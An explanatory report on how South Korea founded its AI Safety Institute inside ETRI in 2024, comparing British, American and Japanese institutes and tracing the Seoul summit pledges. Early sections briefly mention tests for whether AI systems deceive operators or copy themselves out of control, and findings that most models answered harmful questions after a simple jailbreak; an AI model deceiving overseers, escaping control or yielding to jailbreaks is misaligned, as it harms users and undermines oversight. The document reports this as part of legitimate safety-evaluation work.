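# The founding of the Korea AI Safety Institute, 2024

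## What is a national AI safety institute, and which countries had one before South Korea?

The Korea AI Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소), or Korea AISI, is the South Korean government's body for studying and testing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute in Daejeon, six months after the government promised it at the AI Seoul Summit. Britain launched the first national AI safety institute in November 2023, the United States announced its own the same week, and Japan followed in February 2024.

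### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. A comparative report, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical bodies within government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

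Most of the institutes' work is safety evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves where it might cause harm. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to test whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and what it might do to society through bias or manipulation. The British government also planned to test how easily an attacker could break a system's safeguards, and whether a system might deceive its operators or copy itself out of their control.

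*Global AI Safety Institutes* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024) describes an early round of British tests from May 2024. The testers gave questions and tasks to five unnamed large language models, then scored whether each model went along with harmful requests, answered correctly and finished its tasks. The models gave expert-level answers in chemistry and biology, a few of them on a par with people who hold doctorates, but struggled with university-level cybersecurity problems. Some could carry out short tasks without supervision, but not long ones. Most answered plainly harmful questions after a simple "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The scores are long out of date, but a ministry ordinarily could not produce this kind of evidence without such an institute.

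The institutes also do research because the science of evaluation is immature. The British department conceded from the start that a test may fail to find the limits of a system's abilities, so it planned work on better evaluations and on safer ways of building AI. The results go to ministers and regulators as advice, and to foreign counterparts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint testing exercises among the institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a round on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a round on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the last one.

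Unlike a regulator, the British institute cannot order a company to do something or penalise it for refusing. Under its founding paper, it has no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and the department did not intend its tests to certify any system as "safe". Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily, so its work depends on their continued goodwill. British ministers have since proposed a law that would make evaluation compulsory, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Parliament had passed no such law by early 2026.

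The European Union's AI Office does the work of a safety institute and also enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, casts doubt on this combination because companies may be warier of sharing information with a body that can enforce the law against them. It also notes that the office still had no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. The slow hiring could have other causes, so it is weak evidence against combining the roles, but the concern about trust helps explain why other governments kept testing and enforcement apart.

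### Britain and the Bletchley Park summit

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research group on the most capable AI systems of the day, which the government announced in April 2023. On 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. A week later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a House of Lords committee chair that the taskforce would become permanent under the new name (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It would keep its research and testing, while its other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, would stay with policy officials.

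Sunak launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the meeting with moving AI safety from a concern of researchers to one of senior policymakers. Leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for cooperation on safe AI and asked developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing. South Korea signed, as did China. In a narrower agreement, 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as Britain's contribution to that agreement.

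The participants also agreed to meet again about every six months, with South Korea as the next host. By the time South Korea hosted that meeting in May 2024, several of the attending governments had AI safety institutes of their own.

The British institute was part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department asked it to develop and run evaluations, do basic safety research, and set up voluntary channels for governments, companies and researchers to share information. The department argued that the state should do this work because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that tests related to national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

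유 and colleagues, writing for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, found the British institute's structure striking. Its research team reported directly to the secretary of state, and the government ran it rather like a start-up to combine official authority with private-sector expertise and speed. The institute also had by far the most money of the three.

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 it split up the institute's host department, DSIT, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

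### The United States: an institute inside a standards agency

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit, which Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. Days earlier, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave the Department of Commerce new duties. The department would meet them partly through the institute, which would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards.

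In its press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked the new institute to lead federal work on AI safety, especially the evaluation of the most advanced models. The institute's duties were shaped by its host, NIST, which is a standards agency. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks. NIST had already published a voluntary guide for managing AI risks, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023.

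NIST also involved outside organisations on a larger scale than Britain had attempted. In February 2024, a day after naming the institute's leaders, the Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Its five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. Raimondo released the institute's strategy, which included its plans to test advanced models, as the Seoul summit opened (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

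Sources differ on when the American institute began. 유 and colleagues give December 2023 in one table, but their text places the announcement in November. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) gives February 2024 in its overview of the world's institutes, most likely because the American institute had no leadership until then. According to the same overview, the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

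### Japan: a hub for a dozen ministries

Japan's institute grew out of talks in the G7 group of wealthy democracies as much as out of the Bletchley summit. In May 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of G7 talks on rules for generative AI. The talks produced guiding principles and a code of conduct in October. The timeline in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024) lists the British summit next, followed by Kishida's announcement of a Japanese institute in December.

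Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 with its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The IPA already ran a security centre and a certification scheme for IT product security. According to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the new body was to research standards for AI safety evaluation, examine how to carry out such evaluations, and work with the British and American institutes. METI labelled this list provisional. Its wording is more modest than Britain's, which asked the British institute to do the testing itself rather than work out how it should be done.

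The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) gives responsibility for policy to a council of ministries rather than to the institute. The council, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat, would meet two or three times a year to decide the government's position. A steering committee under the institute's director would meet monthly, and five teams at the IPA would do the daily work. The first director, Akiko Murakami, had been an AI researcher at IBM Japan and was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. Ten government ministries and agencies and five public research or technical bodies took part at first, and two more ministries had joined by April 2025.

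The Cabinet Office also published a timetable, which makes it possible to check how quickly a small coordinating body could deliver:

| Task | Planned for 2024 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese translation of NIST's risk framework | End of March | 4 July |
| First comparison of that framework with Japan's AI guidelines for business | End of May | 30 April |
| Guide to what a safety evaluation should cover | July | 18 September |
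| Guide to red-teaming | August (draft) | 25 September |

Three of the four documents were late, but all were published within eight months of the opening. They contain guidance rather than test results, as the institute's mandate would suggest.

The Japanese institute also disclaimed regulatory authority. Its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, gave a seminar talk on AI regulation in July 2024, and the title page of his slides, 平本 (2024), *AIと規制について*, has a note that the institute is not a regulatory department and was offering only general information.

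### What South Korea could take from the three

유 and colleagues published their study in September 2024, after the government had promised an institute but before it opened. They examined the three foreign institutes to work out what a Korean one should do. In their account, Britain had focused on building its own capacity to test models, the United States on developing standards with industry, and Japan on coordinating ministries. They expected the Korean institute to do some of each, with work on testing methods, safety technology, standards, policy research and international exchange. They also wanted it to help industry adopt AI safely without holding back private innovation. The study was advice from a policy institute, so it reflects analysts' thinking and not government decisions.

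The models also differ in who can decide policy. The Japan AI Safety Institute observed in its annual report for 2024 that Britain had put policy and technical decisions in one ministry. In the United States, the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST worked together, and in Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries instructed the institute.

By late 2024 others had joined the three, though how many depends on what counts as an institute. In May 2024 Singapore turned an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, into its safety institute. The EU's AI Office dates from the same month. Canada announced an institute in April and set it up in November, the same month South Korea opened its own.

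### The science ministry and ETRI

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), South Korea's government department for research, digital technology and telecommunications, created Korea AISI and appointed its director. The ministry and its British counterpart, DSIT, jointly hosted the ministers' session in Seoul in May 2024.

ETRI, founded in 1976, is much older than any of the safety institutes. It works on AI, telecommunications, media, and electronic materials and components. MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, a profile for a telecoms trade show, lists about 2,700 employees at the end of 2023, some 1,900 of them researchers, and a research budget of 560 million dollars. As a government-funded research institute, ETRI is a legally separate body. The state pays for much of its research and steers its priorities, but its staff work for the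 institute and not for a ministry. In that respect ETRI was closer to Japan's IPA than to DSIT, though unlike IPA it is primarily a research laboratory.

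## What exactly did South Korea promise at the AI Seoul Summit?

South Korea promised to open an AI safety institute at ETRI, with the aim of doing so before the end of 2024, and to link it with other countries' institutes. It set out these plans in several statements. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced the plan for an institute on 21 May, an official in his office told the press the target year, and science minister Lee Jong-ho named the host on 22 May. The Seoul Declaration, which Yoon and the other leaders adopted on the first day, did not require any country to found an institute.

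Yoon and Rishi Sunak co-hosted the leaders' session on 21 May by video link. Yoon spoke from the State Guest House of the Blue House, the former presidential compound in Seoul. Ministers met in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, where the AI Global Forum, a conference for companies, researchers and officials, also took place that day.

### Yoon's announcement

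In one sentence of *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) told the other leaders that South Korea "also plans to launch an AI Safety Institute", which would "function as a node of the global network" and connect the countries' joint efforts on AI safety. He had just praised Britain and the United States for leading the way with their own institutes, but he did not mention Japan's, which had opened three months earlier.

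He set no date for the institute, gave no location, budget or size, and did not describe its work. He justified it in general terms, saying that governments had to limit the harm AI might do in order to protect social well-being and democracy. The harms he had named earlier in the speech were a widening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). These were quite different from the dangers that the British institute had set out to test for. Safety was only the first of his three themes. He also called for free and open research as a source of economic growth, and for wider access to the benefits of AI.

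South Korea's foreign ministry posted the English text on 5 June as an unofficial translation. The newspaper Asia Economy, also known in English as the Asia Business Daily, translated the same sentence differently. In its article *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, Yoon undertakes to "promote the establishment" of an institute that would join the global network, which sounds weaker than a plan to launch one. The difference probably comes from translation, since Korean officials often use the verb 추진하다 for pushing a project forward, and English versions translate it as "promote", "pursue" or "plan". In both versions, there would be a Korean institute and it would belong to an international network.

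President Yoon's promise to foreign leaders carried political weight, and breaking it would have embarrassed the summit's host. But he did not cite a law or budget that would create the institute.

### The target year and the host

The target year came from an unnamed official in the presidential office, who told Asia Economy that the office aimed to establish the institute within the year. The official said the office was still discussing where and how to set it up and how to fund it.

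The same official described the institute as a national research institution. SK, Samsung and Naver had already started their own "reliability centres", and universities were making similar moves. The official expected these company and university centres to help govern AI in South Korea, while the institute formed alliances with its American, British and Japanese counterparts. This account is more detailed than Yoon's, but it comes from an anonymous official, and the plan was still changing.

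Lee named ETRI as the host of the planned AI safety institute on 22 May, at a press briefing after the ministers' session. According to a Maeil Business Newspaper report on the news portal Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), he credited private companies such as OpenAI and Google with a new wave of innovation, but said the government planned the institute because it could not ignore public anxiety about the risks. He also promised closer cooperation among countries' institutes, measures to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and work on international standards. The report does not include an opening date, budget, staff number, director or reason for choosing ETRI.

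So the government went from saying the location was undecided to naming a host in about a day. The science ministry may have chosen ETRI before the summit and left the announcement to its minister, in which case the presidential official was either being discreet or not fully informed. The decision may also really have been made that late. The first explanation seems likelier, because placing a new body inside an existing institute normally requires that institute's agreement, but neither newspaper report settles it.

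The presidential official's phrase "national research institution" fits a centre inside ETRI only loosely, given ETRI's legal separation from the ministry.

### The Seoul Declaration on safety institutes

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The fourth of its nine paragraphs deals with safety institutes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

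In that paragraph the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". They also "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research and to share good practice by building networks between these organisations.

This wording does not commit any country to founding an institute. The leaders endorse work that some of them had already begun, but they do not ask the others to start. A research programme or a regulator would fit the description as well as an institute would. The wording also sets no deadline, minimum budget or procedure for checking what countries do.

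The ministers' text of 22 May has a longer passage on institutes but is just as flexible. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union affirmed that safety institutes had a "unique role" in international cooperation. They planned to use "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. In the preamble, they acknowledged that their domestic capacities differ. They also called for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. A Korean institute could plausibly contribute there, since tests in English may miss failures that appear in Korean.

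Korean leaders described the declaration in stronger terms than its text supports. Asia Economy's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reports that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told the AI Global Forum that South Korea was working with partners on an AI safety network and that the declaration reflected major countries' commitment to this. In the relevant paragraph of the declaration, the summit leaders only "support" and "strive".

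South Korea's promise to found an institute therefore rests on Yoon's and Lee's own statements. The declaration made the plan look like part of an international effort, but it didn't bind South Korea to carry it out. If the government had dropped the plan, it would have broken its president's promise without breaching the declaration.

### The agreement on a network

The network in Yoon's speech comes from an annex to the declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which the same leaders adopted. In its last paragraph they state a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They also list what cooperation might involve:

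- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limits and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents caused by AI
- exchanging evaluations and datasets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting good security practice in research

All of these are steps the leaders "may" take. The statement lists no members and sets up no secretariat or first meeting, but governments and the press treated it as a decision. The headline on the UK government's summit page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, was that leaders had agreed to launch the first international network of AI safety institutes. The Associated Press, in Newsday (2024), also reported an agreement to build a network of publicly backed institutes. The leaders signed something closer to an ambition than a decision, although the network did form six months later.

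The practical step came from the United States, whose Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced on the first day of the summit that her department would convene the institutes in San Francisco later in 2024. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) presents South Korea's pledge and this American plan as two parts of one development. Tom Ramage is an analyst at the Korea Economic Institute of America, a Washington body registered as the agent of a South Korean public institute, so he is not a detached observer, but his sequence of events is accurate.

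Japanese officials who attended came away with a similar picture. Their trip report, Japan AISI's *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), records that many countries saw a need for a global network of safety organisations and for a division of roles within it. The officials expected the American expert meeting in October, but it took place in November. They also conceded that they could not discuss specifics because Japan's institute was still being built up.

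South Korea was further behind because it did not yet have an institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* describes the Statement of Intent as bringing together publicly backed institutes "that have already been established". On that reading, South Korea had signed up to a group it could not yet join. But in the statement itself, the leaders commend work to "create or expand" such institutions, which covers a country that was only planning one. Yoon's promise of a "node" made sense on those terms, and it gave the government a reason to hurry if it wanted its own institute at the San Francisco meeting.

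### What the companies promised the institutes

Fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the AI Global Forum on 22 May. Six were Korean (Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao) and eight were foreign (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic, Adobe, Cohere and Salesforce), according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. They promised, among other things, to strengthen cooperation with AI safety institutes.

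The planned Korean institute would need that cooperation as much as the British one did. The main Korean developers signed the pledge, and the presidential official had named two of them, Samsung and Naver, as partners. But Lee called the pledge a voluntary commitment. Neither The Korea Times nor Asia Economy reports any promise to give an institute access to a model, or any arrangement specific to the planned Korean institute.

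The business pledge is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made a day earlier. Those commitments concern the companies' own conduct and include a promise not to develop highly advanced AI if they cannot mitigate its risks. Some companies joined both, but Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer that joined the earlier commitments according to Daum's *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*, is not among the 14 firms in the business pledge.

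### Was the idea new?

According to Asia Economy, Yoon first publicly announced a plan for an institute in his summit speech. The presidential official, however, traced the plan to the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, a national technology strategy that the government had unveiled on 9 April 2024 at a meeting Yoon chaired. The strategy aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers through nine technology projects, one of which was "AI safety".

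The strategy focused mainly on chips. At the April meeting, the government set out plans for memory chips that can also process data and for Korean-designed AI processors (Asia Economy, *'Semiconductor Issue Review Meeting' Hosted*, 2024). Six of the nine projects concern chips or related hardware and software.

The AI safety project was a research programme. In the full Korean text of the initiative, dated 25 April, the ministries planned to develop methods for explaining how a model reaches its results, detecting deepfakes and tracing their spread, and finding and removing bias. They also wanted defences against attacks on models, such as poisoning their training data, and techniques for "alignment", which they defined as letting humans control and adjust the behaviour of highly capable future AI. The science ministry was responsible for the project, which would start in 2025. The ministries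 expected results in explainable AI and alignment by 2027.

The tasks do not include a safety institute. The omission is significant because the ministries listed other new bodies, often with a start date. They planned a National AI Committee under the president for June 2024, an AI research hub for the second half of the year and an AI chip centre in the western United States. They also gave the Seoul summit its own entry, and hoped for a minimum agreement there on what states and companies could do to make AI safe. If the government had already decided on an institute by late April, this was an obvious place to include it. The English summary, Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Leap to Global Top 3 in AI—Semiconductor, Advanced Biotechnology & Quantum Technology* (2024), likewise treats AI safety as a set of technologies to develop, such as cybersecurity and deepfake detection.

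The official's account is therefore only partly convincing. The initiative made AI safety a national research priority, which an institute could serve. But funding research on deepfakes and alignment is different from creating a public body to test AI systems, and the April documents contain no decision to create one.

Earlier statements from the science ministry show the same concern with safety but give no sign of a Korean institute. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Lee called for AI to be safe and reliable as long as this did not hinder its development, according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Safety at MWC* (2024) reports that in February 2024, at the Mobile World Congress telecoms trade show, senior ministry official Ryu Jae-myung raised the need for an international organisation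 for safe AI. On 4 April, the ministry set up a high-level AI strategy council whose members included experts on ethics and safety, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

No known ministry statement from before 21 May names a Korean institute. Officials may have discussed one privately, and how quickly Lee came up with a host suggests that they had. In July 2024 the Software Policy & Research Institute said the government made its plan official at the summit, which is consistent with earlier unofficial discussion but does not prove it.

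### What was settled by the evening of 22 May

The responsible minister said that ETRI would host the institute. The 2024 date was less authoritative, since it was only an aim that an unnamed official had given to one newspaper. The government went on to found the institute at ETRI in 2024.

Almost everything else was open:

- **Money.** The presidential office was still looking for a budget and had not published a figure.
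- **Staff.** Neither Yoon nor Lee gave a number, or said whether the institute would hire its own researchers or borrow them from ETRI.
- **Legal basis.** The institute had none. In the April initiative the government was still urging the National Assembly to pass a framework law on AI, a merger of seven bills that had cleared a subcommittee in February 2023.
- **Head.** The government had not named a director or explained how it would choose one.

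## How did the pledge become an institute inside ETRI in six months?

The government opened the institute 189 days after Lee Jong-ho named ETRI as its host. It could move this quickly mainly because the institute was a new unit of ETRI, which already had researchers, a recruitment system and a legal identity, and the National Assembly did not have to pass a law first. Much of the preparation went into deciding what the unit should do and finding someone to run it.

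### June to September: a site, new pay rules and study visits

At a press conference on 27 June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said he was looking for a leading scholar as director and planned to launch the institute within the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. He was the first person to give that target year under his own name.

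By then ETRI had also decided to put the institute in Pangyo, a technology district in Seongnam, just south of Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. The newspaper gives no reason, but Pangyo is much closer to the companies the institute would work with and to the Seoul universities where it might recruit.

The day before Bang spoke, the government had allowed state-funded research institutes to spend royalties from their technology on salaries, which in effect removed a cap on researchers' pay. ETRI stood to gain the most, having earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. Bang said the change made it possible to hire the best scholars, and he expected the job to attract them because this would be the country's only such institute.

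Officials also visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study the institutes there. The government then worked out the Korean institute's vision, functions and operating plan through advisory committees and a preparatory committee. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports the events in this order but doesn't date them or name the committee members. All of them happened before 18 October, when the science ministry presented the result.

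The study of the same three foreign institutes by 유 and colleagues also dates from this period. The Software Policy & Research Institute put it online on 23 July, before the September journal issue. The researchers advised on the institute's work and asked the government to create a legal basis for bringing in skilled people and technology from the private sector. They also noted that other countries had given the heads of their institutes authority over major decisions. The October plan, as the newspaper describes it, covers much the same work as the study recommended but contains no special legal basis for hiring.

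### 18 October: the Information and Communication Strategy Committee

The ministry took its plan to the 17th meeting of the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, the government's decision-making body for digital policy. Its 25 members include the prime minister, other ministers and people from outside government. Yoo Sang-im, who had replaced Lee as science minister, told the meeting that the next one to two years would decide whether South Korea could become a leading country in AI and digital technology.

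According to Asia Business Daily, the committee "deliberated and approved" a three-year plan for cloud computing at this meeting, but members only "shared" the plans for setting up and running the safety institute. The difference in wording suggests that the ministry was informing the committee and did not need a vote. That would fit the government's approach, since it had already chosen a host and was asking it to create a unit.

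The plan gave the institute three divisions and offices on the fourth floor of the Global R&D Center in Pangyo. The institute's stated vision was to become a global hub for AI safety "representing the Asia-Pacific region", which was ambitious because Japan and Singapore already had institutes. The ministry was still hiring a director almost four months after Bang had talked about candidates.

The ministry planned to open the institute in November and then send it to the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco on 20–21 November. This left about a month to finish the preparations.

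### November: San Francisco first, then the opening

The institute did not open in time for the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. Its first director, the information security professor Kim Myung-joo, attended, but the opening ceremony took place six days after the meeting ended. The delay seems to have done South Korea little harm, because the network still counted it among its ten members.

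Kim described the meeting to reporters on 27 November. The members had made the United States chair of the network and would choose a vice-chair at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. South Korea had promised to sign memorandums of understanding with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, and planned to exchange technology, staff and policy ideas with them. Participants had also discussed deepfakes and ways to mark AI-generated content.

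The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reports from the same briefing that South Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI systems answer the same question differently depending on language and culture. It also reports that Kim had talked to European officials about helping Korean companies navigate the EU's AI rules.

The joint study is the more concrete of the two, and it follows the Seoul ministers' call for tests that account for linguistic diversity. All of this comes from Kim's account, and most of it concerned future plans. But Yoon had promised in May that the institute would be a "node" in a global network, and it had at least joined that network by the day it opened.

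The ceremony took place at the Global R&D Center. The guests included Ryu Gwang-jun, who led the ministry's science and technology innovation bureau; Yeom Jae-ho, vice-chair of the National AI Committee; and Lee Kyung-woo, the presidential secretary for AI and digital policy. More than 40 people came from companies, universities and research institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

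At the same event, 24 organisations signed an agreement to form an AI safety consortium around the institute and cooperate on policy research, evaluation, and research and development. The members included Naver, KT and Kakao, three of the six Korean signatories of May's business pledge, as well as Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University.

The consortium resembled the American one but was much smaller. Kim said each company and university had presented what it could contribute, but neither newspaper reports that a company offered the institute access to a model.

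### What being part of ETRI means

ETRI handles hiring for the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose *AISI Career* page links to ETRI's recruitment site. Two researchers who had worked on the 2024 study of foreign institutes, 노재원 and 조지연, later moved to Korea AISI, and *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety") lists ETRI e-mail addresses for both. Other staff are on loan, including Kim, whose university seconded him.

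The institute makes cooperation agreements under its own name. 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that in June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of advanced AI. The signing took place at ETRI's Seoul office, and the agreement extended one that the science ministry had made with OpenAI in October 2025. Such a memorandum is usually not a binding contract. Since ETRI is the legal entity, it would presumably have to be the party to anything binding.

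The institute also began work before it had a basis in law. On 17 December 2024, three weeks after it opened, a National Assembly committee approved the bill that became the AI Basic Act, which included a legal basis for the institute (Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*). Lawmakers had merged 19 bills to produce it. They passed it on 26 December, and it took effect in January 2026. Article 12 deals with the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list, 2026).

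Waiting for the act to take effect would have delayed the institute's opening by more than a year. A separate public body would probably have needed a law or similar formal decision, plus its own budget, pay rules and administrative staff.

Six months was still not especially quick by the standards of the other countries:

| Country | Announced | Opened | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 October 2023 | 1–2 November 2023 | About a week |
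| United States | 1–2 November 2023 | February 2024, when it got its leaders | About three months |
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | About two months |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | About seven months |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Less than a month |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | About six months |

Britain and Singapore had the shortest waits because they gave existing teams a new name and role. Japan's institute is the closest comparison to Korea's, since it was also a new unit inside an existing public body. But it only had to write guidance and coordinate ministries, which takes less preparation than building a laboratory to test models.

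### Why ETRI?

The ministry explained much more fully why South Korea needed an institute than why ETRI should host it. The newspaper accounts of the October plan and the opening give no reason for the choice and mention no competing host. If the location was still undecided the day before Lee named ETRI, officials had other hosts in mind but did not make them public.

Judging by the foreign institutes, the main alternatives to ETRI were a team inside the ministry, as in Britain; a standards agency, as in the United States; or a university, as in Singapore. The government could also have founded an independent research institute. ETRI was the option that most favoured research and a natural choice for the science ministry, which already directed state research on digital technology through bodies like it.

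Kim made a similar case in a September 2025 interview with ZDNet Korea, saying that other countries' institutes do policy work and evaluation, while South Korea's also does research. He was wrong about Britain, whose institute has had basic safety research in its mandate from the start. But Korea AISI's research does look like ordinary ETRI work. In 2025, about ten people were running two government-funded projects, one on detecting deepfakes in real time and the other on helping AI systems recover after an attack.

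Access to computing is the best-documented benefit. Kim said the Pangyo building did not have enough electrical power for the institute's needs, so his staff used resources at ETRI in Daejeon and at an AI centre in Gwangju. By then they had evaluated seven Korean and foreign models. They also expected to receive AI chips from the government. An independent institute in the same building would have had to find that capacity elsewhere, though not necessarily all from ETRI, since Kim's staff also used the Gwangju centre. The power shortage resulted partly from ETRI's own plan to put the institute in Pangyo instead of at its headquarters.

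ETRI also lent the institute the eight employees it opened with, so it could start before recruiting its own. The new pay rules might have helped with recruitment too, but using them would have meant spending royalties that ETRI had earned from other work. None of the reports shows that ETRI did this for the institute's researchers.

### The objections, and Kim's reply

On the day the institute opened, Asia Business Daily reported that the institute's tie with ETRI limited it. The newspaper wrote that the institute had too few people for international cooperation and thorough safety work, while the British institute was far larger and paid well enough to attract strong candidates.

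The paper does not show that ETRI caused the shortage. The number of permanent posts depended on the government, which, according to ZDNet Korea, delivered fewer than it had promised. An independent institute with the same allocation would have been just as short of researchers and would have had to use some of its posts for administration. The objection is stronger on pay, because an institute with its own rules might have offered more. 유 and colleagues had wanted the government to solve this problem with a legal basis for hiring.

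The second objection concerns the institute's standing abroad. In English, the Korea AI Safety Institute is an institute inside an institute, and Kim told ZDNet Korea that foreign partners sometimes found this strange when they signed memorandums with his organisation. The repetition comes from translation, because in Korean ETRI is a 연구원 and the safety institute is a 연구소. The American safety institute was also part of a larger institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

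The partners may have been more concerned about whether they were dealing with the South Korean government. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whereas ETRI is legally separate from the science ministry, so a foreign official who signs with Korea AISI signs with a unit two steps away from a minister. Kim did not say this was what puzzled them, but it would explain the reaction better than a repeated word.

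ETRI's business also creates a possible conflict of interest, which the newspapers do not discuss. ETRI develops AI and earns royalties from its technology, so the institute could one day have to test a system that ETRI or one of its customers had built. There is no sign that this has happened, but the institute would be more credible if its host had no AI products.

ZDNet Korea reports that these arrangements had led to calls to separate the institute from ETRI, but does not say who was making them. Kim replied briefly that an advantage of being part of ETRI was access to its vast resources. The interviewer noted that he was reluctant to say more.

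He did not defend the arrangement on principle or reject separation. His answer would be a good reason to keep the institute inside ETRI while it depended on ETRI's computers, but a weaker one if the government gave the institute its own. As the head of a unit inside ETRI, he also could not easily argue in public for leaving it.

The institute was still part of ETRI in February 2026, when ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조* reported on its AI security workshop. The institute ran the workshop with two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE, using money from the US State Department. So being part of ETRI did not prevent it from working directly with foreign partners, even if some of them found the arrangement odd.

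### Was it the world's sixth?

Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute* called it the world's sixth such national research institute, but named only Britain and the United States among the first five. ZDNet Korea's 2025 article lists all five as Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada. South Korea had promised to sign memorandums with the same five countries after San Francisco.

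The claim is correct if it ranks national bodies that governments had designated as AI safety institutes by opening date. South Korea's opened at most a few weeks after Canada's. Ranked by announcement date, South Korea's would be fifth or sixth, depending on whether Singapore announced its institute before Yoon's speech.

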